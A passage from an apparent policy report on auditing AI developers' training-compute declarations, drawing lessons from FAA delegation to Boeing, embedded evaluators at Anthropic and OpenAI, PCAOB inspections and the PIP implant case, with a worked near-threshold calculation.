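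The FAA lacked important information about MCAS. During development, Boeing changed the software to let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far as first planned, and not all of the FAA engineers assessing the risk learned of the change. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing staff decided in 2013 to describe MCAS outside the company as part of an existing function, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to this.

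A compute declaration could have a similar gap. A delegated engineer might approve a total of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company might then extend the reinforcement learning until the true total passes 10^26. If nobody has to send the regulator a revised total, the original approval stays on file and the duties never apply.

In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the delegated employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

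The FAA had too few people to notice. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, or roughly 32 for each FAA employee. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could fly again, Boeing inappropriately influenced the agency's simulator tests of pilots' reactions. They also reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. The FAA replied that the report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

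The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A regulator that copied that process and enforced it strictly could therefore repeat the failure.

### The 2020 reforms and later evidence

Congress changed the system in December 2020. For manufacturers of large airliners, the FAA must now approve each new unit member individually, and it is illegal for a company supervisor to interfere with a member's work. The FAA must also give unit members an adviser inside the agency. Before it delegates a finding on a critical system, it must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

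Two months later, the inspector general still thought that "much work remains", according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

Evidence since then is mixed. In November 2021 the FAA told Boeing that some of the people it proposed lacked the required expertise, which suggests that individual approval catches weak candidates. In February 2024 a panel of experts appointed under the new law found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but managers could still influence members' pay and their ranking for layoffs.

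In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly over pressure on a unit member with delegated authority. The FAA said another Boeing employee had pressed the member to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the member had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Such pressure persisted three years after the reforms, but the member still reached an unwelcome conclusion and the regulator found out.

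The best-known recent failure is weaker evidence about delegation. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not refitted four bolts. Investigators criticised the FAA's supervision of the factory, but the fault was in the aircraft's assembly, not in a design approved by delegated engineers. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years and let the company resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes. Nobody has compared delegation with and without the reforms, as the Gujarat experiment did for pollution audits, so it is hard to say how much the reforms helped.

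### The case for delegation

The strongest argument for delegation is that it saves staff and money. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that bringing all the work inside the agency would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. One official estimate from 2004 put designees' share of the FAA's certification work at over 90%. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. An official committee that reviewed certification after the 737 MAX crashes still considered delegation an appropriate tool.

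This record doesn't transfer easily to compute audits, because an AI developer's managers have less reason than an aircraft manufacturer's to want an honest delegate. Approving an unsafe aircraft can cost the manufacturer billions, as the 737 MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion. A developer that understates its training compute avoids legal duties, and no crash will expose the understatement.

The FAA would need thousands of extra staff to replace its delegates, whereas the hypothetical compute programme needs only four or five training engineers. A regulator should therefore try paying those engineers properly before it delegates their work to the companies.

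### Outsiders working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems. Anthropic announced the first in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and named METR in October (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI had already hosted METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, for a three-week pilot, which Reuters reported later. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All of this work concerns safety, not compute.

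The payment details below come mainly from AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and many of the November terms come from documents that thezvi quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Summer pilot at OpenAI | November agreements at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | Anthropic chose Accenture | By agreement with OpenAI | OpenAI chose all four, and can often approve individual team members |
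| Funding | METR's own money, under the plan announced in September | Anthropic pays | Unclear, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies | Unclear for the other three; METR's general rule applies |
| Headcount | Six | A "dedicated team" of unstated size | Two, one from each organisation | Six from Apollo; unclear for the others |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Employee-like access is the aim, but METR had more in October | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | Models, records and staff agreed in advance; no internal Slack messages |
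| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | More limited than METR's | A broad summary; only OpenAI received the full 61-page report | Apollo will publish two reports; Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR can dispute a redaction publicly | Unclear | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose it | OpenAI can remove confidential information; Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions |

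METR's arrangement at Anthropic gives the evaluators the most freedom. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR's other staff who work with Anthropic cannot see what the six evaluators are doing. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for rivals, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the need is great enough. Infobae reports that Anthropic considers information about computing power and training too commercially sensitive to make public. METR's staff might therefore learn how much compute a model used but be unable to publish it. That restriction would not matter if a regulator received the figure in confidence, but neither company is known to have its evaluators report to a regulator.

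Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside large banks. The company admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that the regulator chooses the bank examiners and receives their reports. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the number of people, saying in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about auditing all of a company's safety practices, but six people with the right skills could check one model's compute figure thoroughly.

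### Independence and scope

METR refuses AI companies' money, but AFP reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A company can also influence a report without paying for it. Anthropic had a chance to review and edit the published summary of METR's unpaid assessment of an earlier Claude model, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text.

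Accenture has closer commercial ties to Anthropic, which pays for its evaluation work. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation contract, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on minimum standards of independence. They wrote that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not seem to meet.

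Accenture's advantage is its size, with about 799,000 employees. Both it and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture says Faculty, the specialist AI firm it acquired, has tested models for several leading developers. A company like this could probably supply data-centre technicians and security specialists faster than a non-profit could. A compute regulator might reasonably use it at developers where it has no other business.

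OpenAI's November agreements have a different weakness, their narrow scope. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo can examine only agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has promised Apollo not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and another of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027.

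Limits like these may suit a study of how one model behaves, but they would stop a compute auditor from looking for a training run the company left out.

Restricting which employees assessors can talk to freely has a similar effect. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In a compute audit, such an employee might tell auditors about a second cluster they had missed.

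OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no settled standards yet, that the company expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, and similar access would let a compute inspector re-run part of a training job, provided the inspector chose the checkpoints.

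Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about trade secrets. Reuters reported in October that they had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as talks went on. METR proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose any limits on their access. Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

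### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord that would make outside assessment normal at the largest developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary accord. It calls for four layers of oversight at each company: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

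Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Desai warns that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

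Under the accord, external auditors report to the company's board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. This could work well for a faulty safety control, which the board has reasons to want repaired, but the company may benefit from leaving an understated compute figure uncorrected. The accord also concerns safety controls, so an auditor could complete the work it describes without counting the company's chips.

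### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and that it did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

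Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a joint letter, the three fired employees said they feared the dismissals had discouraged former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI rejects this account. It said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). It agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it would still bring in outside evaluators.

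Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not published details of what the researchers did, but the dispute matters for compute audits either way. If the researchers are right, a company can remove the people who help an investigation most. If OpenAI is right, its other employees still do not know exactly what is allowed, and a cautious engineer might decline to tell an auditor why the scheduler's records have an odd gap.

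### Conditions for accepting industry nominees

A regulator would need the power to veto any nominee before relying on them to verify compute. For example, the company could propose six people, and the regulator could test them on the same planted-error cases it uses for licensed auditors, then choose two. It should be able to remove either of them later. The FAA gained a similar power only after the 737 MAX crashes. For teams of outsiders, the regulator should also make the final decision on each member, as the European Commission does with its Article 92 experts.

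Like licensed auditors, nominees should report directly to the regulator. Their reports should include any disagreements with colleagues, which a company manager might otherwise edit out. Protecting trade secrets doesn't justify redacting a report that the regulator can keep confidential. The regulator should speak to each nominee privately every month or so, and require a revised compute total within days if the company extends a run or adds more reinforcement learning. With those rules, the regulator would be less likely to miss a change like the one Boeing made to MCAS.

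Employees who act for the regulator need protection from more than dismissal, because managers can also punish people through pay and layoff rankings, as the 2024 panel on Boeing found. The company should need the regulator's consent to dismiss, demote or reassign these employees while they act for the regulator and for perhaps two years afterwards. The regulator could also compare their pay with that of similar colleagues. An outside evaluator needs an equivalent guarantee that the company cannot withdraw access halfway through an audit.

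Employees who answer a nominee's questions also need protection. The regulator could publish a list of the records and subjects they may discuss, so that they know what counts as a leak. A company that suspected misconduct could immediately suspend an employee's access to sensitive files, but keep paying the employee until the regulator had examined the evidence.

The remaining condition is back-checks by people with no tie to the company. Suppose developers' own engineers did the technical work for all 50 visits in the hypothetical programme. The regulator's engineers could repeat ten of those visits in full, at 15 days each, and spend three days reviewing each of the other 40. That would take 270 days a year, or one and a half engineers, compared with just over four if the regulator's engineers did all 50 visits themselves.

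The saving would leave the regulator with only one or two people able to recognise a false explanation. If one resigned, the regulator would be in a similar position to the FAA office that had 47 employees to supervise 1,500 delegates. A regulator that uses nominees should therefore keep at least three training engineers of its own. If it cannot do that, or cannot secure the other conditions, it should treat a nominee's report as evidence supplied by the company. Inspectors can use such a report to find the right records, but they should not rely on it alone to decide whether a model is above the threshold.

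## Check the inspectors' work and settle who answers for errors

An engineer who reports that a training run fell slightly below a compute threshold frees the developer from the legal duties that apply above it, whether the engineer works for an audit firm, the government or the developer itself. The regulator therefore needs a way to check the engineer's report and a rule about who is responsible if it is wrong. No regulator is known to have either for training compute, so the evidence comes mostly from financial auditing and medical devices.

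### Five controls for every report

To preserve the evidence, the inspection team should copy the scheduler's records, meter readings and training logs on the first day of a visit and calculate a cryptographic hash of each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). A reviewer can then confirm years later that the files haven't changed, but not that the records were true when the team copied them.

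The report should also state a margin of error and explain where it comes from. A second engineer then estimates the total from the copied files without seeing the first engineer's answer, because people's estimates tend to be close to a number they already know.

A file review cannot reveal a cluster that the first team never found. For that, the regulator needs on-site back-checks like those in Gujarat.

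The last control is a procedure for disputes. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. In a compute audit, the inspector should correct factual errors such as a wrong chip count. If the company simply thinks the utilisation estimate is too high, the regulator should print the objection beside the finding and leave the estimate unchanged. Someone who did not sign the report should decide any appeal within a fixed time.

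If the hypothetical programme reviewed and back-checked its own inspectors' visits at the rate suggested for company nominees, it would need 5.7 training engineers instead of 4.2.

### A run reported just below the threshold

Suppose an inspector estimates that the cluster of 50,000 chips that ran for 100 days used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP for training, about 4% below the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

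| Step | Inspector's entry | What the reviewer needs in order to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip | Inventory, sampled serial numbers and the manufacturer's specification |
| Chip time | 108 million of the 120 million available chip-hours | Full scheduler records, with a reason for counting or excluding each job |
| Utilisation | 24%, give or take 2 percentage points | Code, data and checkpoints for the repeated segments, and the treatment of repeated operations |
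| Later reinforcement learning, on other chips | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | The same records for those chips |

The main calculation is:

108,000,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.24 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Reinforcement learning brings the total to 9.6 × 10^25. Even if the reinforcement learning figure is exact, uncertainty about utilisation gives a range from 8.9 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26. The report should therefore conclude that the best estimate is below the threshold, but too close to it to tell whether the run crossed it.

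The reviewer repeats the multiplication and gets the same answer, then looks at the 12 million chip-hours that the inspector left out. Five million of them went to jobs that the company had labelled as failed experiments. But according to the logs, the main run started from a checkpoint that those jobs produced, so they were part of training the model. Including them adds 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP and moves the best estimate to just over 10^26. A reviewer who had received only the inspector's spreadsheet would have missed this.

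Repeating more segments might reduce the uncertainty about utilisation to half a percentage point. The range would still run from 9.9 × 10^25 to 1.03 × 10^26, so the law has to say who bears the burden of proof. The safety duties could reasonably apply unless the developer can show that it stayed below the threshold, since the developer keeps the records. A regulator should need stronger proof to impose a fine.

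### How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to check the work of firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI safety.

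The PCAOB's inspectors choose some of a firm's finished audits and review parts of each. They mainly check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), three of 64 audits failed this check. In one, Deloitte had used too small a sample to test revenue at part of a consumer goods company. The firm can respond to a draft before the board issues the final report.

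PCAOB inspectors work from the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures, without direct access to the client's managers or books, so they often cannot tell whether the accounts themselves are wrong. A compute regulator that only reviewed files would have the same limitation.

The table gives recent deficiency rates. The rates for individual firms come from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, and the rate for mid-sized firms comes from Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) covers a separate inspection programme, which may count faults differently.

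| Audits inspected | Inspection year | Share with deficiencies |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 2025 | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 2025 | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 2025 | 9% |
| KPMG | 2025 | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 2025 | 33% |
| BDO | 2025 | 34% |
| Eight mid-sized firms | 2024 | About half |
| Audits of brokerage firms | 2025 | 66% |

Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

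### Why these are not failure rates for all audits

The PCAOB deliberately focuses its inspections on work where it is more likely to find problems. It picked 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because they seemed risky and 12 at random, and a team studying particular topics chose the other four. It concentrates on the hardest parts of each audit, and it warns that its selection does not represent all the firm's work.

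All three deficient Deloitte audits were among the risky ones. The 12 audits picked at random had no deficiencies, but 12 is too few to prove much. If 22% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would still include no deficient audits about 5% of the time.

A compute regulator's figures could mislead in the same way. Suppose ten of its 50 yearly reports concern runs near a threshold, and 40% of those are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 40. That makes six of the 50 reports wrong, or 12%. If the regulator back-checks eight of the reports on runs near the threshold and two of the others, it should expect errors in about a third of its sample. It should choose some cases at random within each group and publish the results for the two groups separately.

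Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The combined rate for the Big Four, the first four firms in the table, rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the latest fall at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had also replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The article suggests that the new board removed findings its inspectors had proposed, but describes this as speculation.

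The mix of risk-based and random selections at Deloitte hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so a switch to easier cases is not an obvious explanation. Outsiders cannot determine the cause, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. A compute regulator could avoid this uncertainty by publishing how many findings it changed or dropped after companies saw the drafts, and why.

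### The breast-implant auditor

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French manufacturer of silicone breast implants. It hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as the notified body that had to approve its implants for sale in the EU. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP's quality system and design file but did not test the implants.

From October 2002, PIP filled many of its breast implants with an unapproved industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its audits in advance, and before each one PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid traces of the industrial gel, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020). French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

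PIP deleted records of the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but did not falsify its purchases of the approved gel, which left a clue in its accounts. The Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, noted that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. The auditors had checked the purchasing department and could have asked the only approved supplier how much gel it had delivered.

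Compute accounting relies on the same kind of comparison. A company might delete a hidden training run from the scheduler's records but be unable to change the electricity supplier's bills. An inspector who gets those bills directly from the supplier can look for power use that the declared jobs do not explain.

### What the courts decided about TÜV Rheinland

The main legal question was when an auditor must investigate. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. If it had evidence that a product might break the rules, however, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national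 law.

TÜV Rheinland argued that it had no reason to compare gel with implants, and that doing so was complicated because an auditor would have to separate one gel from many other materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The Cour de cassation upheld the lower court's view that the mismatch was itself an obvious warning, and that the auditors should have responded with an unannounced visit. The court also upheld the liability of TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, a subcontractor on the audits.

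French courts disagreed about when the auditors should have noticed. The Paris Court of Appeal rejected the claims of women who received implants before September 2006, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). A court in Aix-en-Provence held the company responsible from April 2001. The Cour de cassation overturned that part of the ruling because the discrepancy the Aix court relied on dated from 2004, and it sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon.

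In January 2026, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each, EFE reported. Their lawyer expected more such rulings over the next two years.

German courts reached the opposite result. The Bundesgerichtshof ruled in 2020 that TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP did not protect patients. It held that patients could in principle sue under the general law of negligence, but they still lost. TÜV Rheinland (2023) counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims.

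PIP deceived its auditor too, and a criminal court convicted PIP's managers for it. But that does not settle whether the auditor was careful enough. A compute law should require inspectors to compare capacity with declared use at every audit, so that nobody has to argue years later about whether they had enough reason to be suspicious.

People harmed by an AI model would have a harder case to prove than the women with PIP implants did. They would need to show that the inspector's mistake released the developer from a particular duty, and that meeting that duty would have prevented the harm.

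### Liability of public inspectors and company nominees

In the United States, federal employees are generally immune from personal negligence claims over their work, so an injured person has to sue the government. But the government is also immune when its officials were exercising policy discretion. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that this immunity covered the FAA's spot checks of aircraft designs, which barred claims over two fatal fires. Four years later it let a family sue over a polio vaccine because they alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required.

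A detailed inspection procedure could therefore expose a government to more claims. If the rules tell inspectors to sample 59 scheduler entries and they sample only 20, the government cannot easily call the shortfall a policy choice. This is a reason to write rules that inspectors have enough staff to follow, rather than vague ones.

The EU must compensate people for damage its officials cause, but a claimant normally has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect them.

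Company nominees may not share the government's protection from negligence claims. In 1990 a US appeals court held that doctors whom the FAA appoints to examine pilots are not government employees for the purpose of such claims. An engineer who works for an AI developer and inspects it on the regulator's behalf might be in a similar position. The developer would usually pay for the engineer's negligence, but it may also have benefited from the mistake.

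Deliberate deception can be a crime, though it is hard to prove against an individual. In 2022 a Texas jury acquitted a former Boeing pilot accused of misleading the FAA about the 737 MAX's flight-control software.

| | Authorised auditor | Government inspector | Company nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually pays for negligence | The audit firm or its insurer | The state, where the law allows a claim | The nominee's employer |
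| Likely personal consequence | Loss of licence | Discipline at work | Removal by the regulator |
| Main obstacle for an injured person | Showing that the auditor owed them a duty | State immunity | Showing that the nominee owed them a duty |

A compute law could settle in advance who answers for many errors. The developer should remain responsible for its own declaration, whatever an inspector concludes. An audit firm that fails to follow the required procedure should be liable up to an amount it can insure, and without limit if it deliberately falsifies its findings. Unlimited liability for honest mistakes would drive away small firms, which the regulator needs. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. An inspector whose stated range included the true figure should not be liable just because the best estimate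 fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

### What a public summary should disclose

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some compute findings secret. A competitor who learned the number of chips, the length of the training run and the chip utilisation could work out how efficiently the developer trains. But if everything stays secret, the public cannot tell a careful inspection from a lenient one.

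The PCAOB handles this by calling an audited company "Issuer A" and naming only its industry. That would not work for a handful of AI developers, since readers could guess which one had 50,000 chips. The regulator can instead name the developer and withhold the sensitive numbers. Brundage and colleagues suggest a standard format for safety audits, with a redacted version for the public and the full report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A compute regulator should always receive the full report, and its public summary should state:

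- the conclusion: above the threshold, below it or too close to tell;
- the checks the inspectors made, the size of their samples and which calculations they did independently;
- any access the company refused and any records it could not produce;
- who chose and paid the inspectors, and what ties they had to the company;
- who requested each redaction, the general reason for it and whether it hides anything that weakens the conclusion;
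- any finding that changed after the company saw the draft;
- the date and version of the model that the finding covers, and what would make it out of date.

Evaluators at AI companies have negotiated some of these terms for themselves, but a regulator could make them standard.

Delayed publication can also encourage companies to fix problems. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them if the firm has not dealt with them by then. On 1 September, the PCAOB (2026) released additional parts of two earlier reports for this reason. A compute regulator could do the same with weaknesses in a developer's record-keeping. It should not delay saying that a model has passed a threshold, because the legal duties apply immediately.

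An appeal need not delay the whole summary either. When an audit firm asks the SEC to review a finding, the PCAOB normally has to publish a redacted version of the report in the meantime, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

### Warning signs

An inspector who never reports a problem may be lenient, or may have visited only honest companies. If 10% of declarations contain a serious error, an inspector who makes 12 visits a year has a 28% chance of encountering none in the first year. Over three years the chance falls to about 2%, so an inspector who has reported no problems in that time deserves a closer look.

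The reviewer can more easily spot when an inspector has relied heavily on the company's own calculations. The reviewer can count how many figures the inspector worked out independently, and look for arithmetic mistakes that appear in both the company's declaration and the inspector's report, which are strong evidence of copying.

The scope of an inspection can shrink gradually. A team might re-run three segments of training in its first year, one in the second and none in the third, with a plausible excuse for each cut. The regulator should compare the checks it ordered over several years with those the team carried out, and ask whether the company proposed the cuts.

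When an inspector leaves to work for an inspected company, the regulator should review the inspector's recent findings about that company, starting with the close cases. PCAOB inspectors treat such moves as an independence issue, and employment relationships were among the most common independence problems they found at Deloitte in 2025. All these warning signs can have innocent explanations, but they help the regulator decide where to back-check next.

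### Who can repeat the inspection

A country with five training engineers will soon have sent all of them to every major developer. They may also have trained together and share the same assumptions. If each engineer misses 20% of errors, two engineers checking the same work in turn will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but about 11% if half of each engineer's misses come from an assumption they share.

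The regulator can reduce this overlap by bringing in people with different experience. An engineer from a national supercomputing centre or a foreign regulator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could estimate utilisation from the copied files. Test cases with planted errors would show which mistakes the regular inspectors tend to share.

Some back-checks don't need a training engineer. A technician can recount chips, and an accountant can compare electricity bills and cloud invoices with the declared chip-hours. Stein and colleagues distinguish between collecting evidence and judging it, and a regulator can use different people for each. In the PIP case, someone with no medical training could have asked the supplier how much gel it had sold.

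If only one available engineer has no ties to the industry, the regulator should use that person mainly as a reviewer. In a year, the engineer could review 60 reports, at three days each, or make 12 full visits. The regulator should still keep some of the engineer's time for return visits. Reviewing all 50 reports in the hypothetical programme would take 150 days and leave 30, enough for two unannounced visits.

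## Assign each check to the arrangement that suits it

A regulator can use different arrangements within one audit. On a single visit, a licensed technician could count the chips, one of the company's engineers could explain the scheduler's labels, and a government engineer could decide whether the run passed the threshold. Stein and colleagues offer a method for dividing work like this, but they designed it for audits of AI companies' governance, security and models. They mention audits of computing resources without assessing them, so using the method for compute means extending it.

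### How Stein and colleagues decide who should audit

They compared nine auditing systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's system for large online platforms. For each, they asked who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditors.

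They then ranked the industries by market concentration and by "criticality", which combines four measures:

- potential harm to outsiders, based on national risk registers;
- uncertainty about the risks, based on the length of international standards and how many are still in development;
- the cost of verifying a company's claims, based on how invasive the audit is;
- the sensitivity of the information, based on government secrecy classifications.

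Public bodies generally did more of the auditing where criticality and concentration were high. In nuclear cybersecurity, officials and plant staff both collect the evidence, and officials judge it. Radio devices are less dangerous and far more numerous, so private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

The regulator picks the type of auditor that best fits the answers to two questions. It first asks how critical the audit is. If the audit is critical, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. The company may choose the auditor only if the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. The regulator then asks who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Having many audits to do and little sensitive information to protect both favour private auditors.

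Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to an AI model's inner workings. A testing team might combine officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Under public oversight, private auditors could check governance and security and run standard tests that need only the model's answers.

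Stein and colleagues assumed that an audit works better when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry, but they did not measure whether any of the nine systems worked. Their comparison therefore shows what governments do, including any mistakes. For example, they count aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement, even though manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. A compute regulator can use the method to decide which questions to ask, but it does not prove that a particular division of work will succeed.

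### Applying the method to compute

| Task | Criticality | Who could collect the evidence | Who should judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking connections | Low | Licensed technicians | A licensed auditor |
| Checking power and scheduler records | Medium | Licensed auditors, with explanations from company engineers | A licensed auditor in clear cases, a public engineer in close ones |
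| Compute accounting | High near a threshold, low elsewhere | Auditors assigned by the regulator | A licensed auditor in clear cases, a public engineer in close ones |
| Re-running parts of the training | High | A public engineer, with company staff operating the machines | A public engineer |
| Deciding whether the run passed the threshold | High | All of the above | The regulator |

Chip counts suit private auditors because there are many chips to check, each serial number either matches the inventory or does not, and the visit reveals few secrets. A cluster missing from the inventory is a more serious danger, and counting declared chips won't uncover it. Public staff should look for undeclared clusters themselves by comparing the inventory with electricity bills and chip sales.

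The company's engineers can explain the labels in the scheduler's records, but they should not make the final decision on which jobs count, because every job they exclude lowers the declared total.

In compute accounting, how critical an audit is depends on the case. An auditor can tell without an expert estimate that the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example passes the European threshold, but a small error in its utilisation could decide whether it passes the American states' threshold. Stein and colleagues rate how critical whole types of audit are, but a compute regulator should also rate each declaration.

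Re-running part of the training most resembles the tests that Stein and colleagues want public bodies to handle, since the inspector needs the developer's code, data and checkpoints. Public bodies will also find it hardest to recruit for this work. Stein and colleagues measure the rarity of a skill by its market salary, and put a nuclear cybersecurity analyst at $122,000. The lowest salary that METR advertised for a cyberforensics specialist was more than three times that. The steps of the method therefore conflict, because criticality is a reason to use public staff, while it is more efficient to use whoever already employs the engineers. The regulator can resolve this by reserving its own engineers for re-runs and close cases.

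The final decision involves no such conflict. It takes little time once the evidence is ready, and it determines whether legal duties apply.

### Comparing the three arrangements

| | Authorised external auditor | Government inspector | Industry nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Good if the regulator assigns and pays the auditor, poor if the company does | No client to lose, but open to political pressure and industry job offers | Poor, because the company controls the nominee's pay or access |
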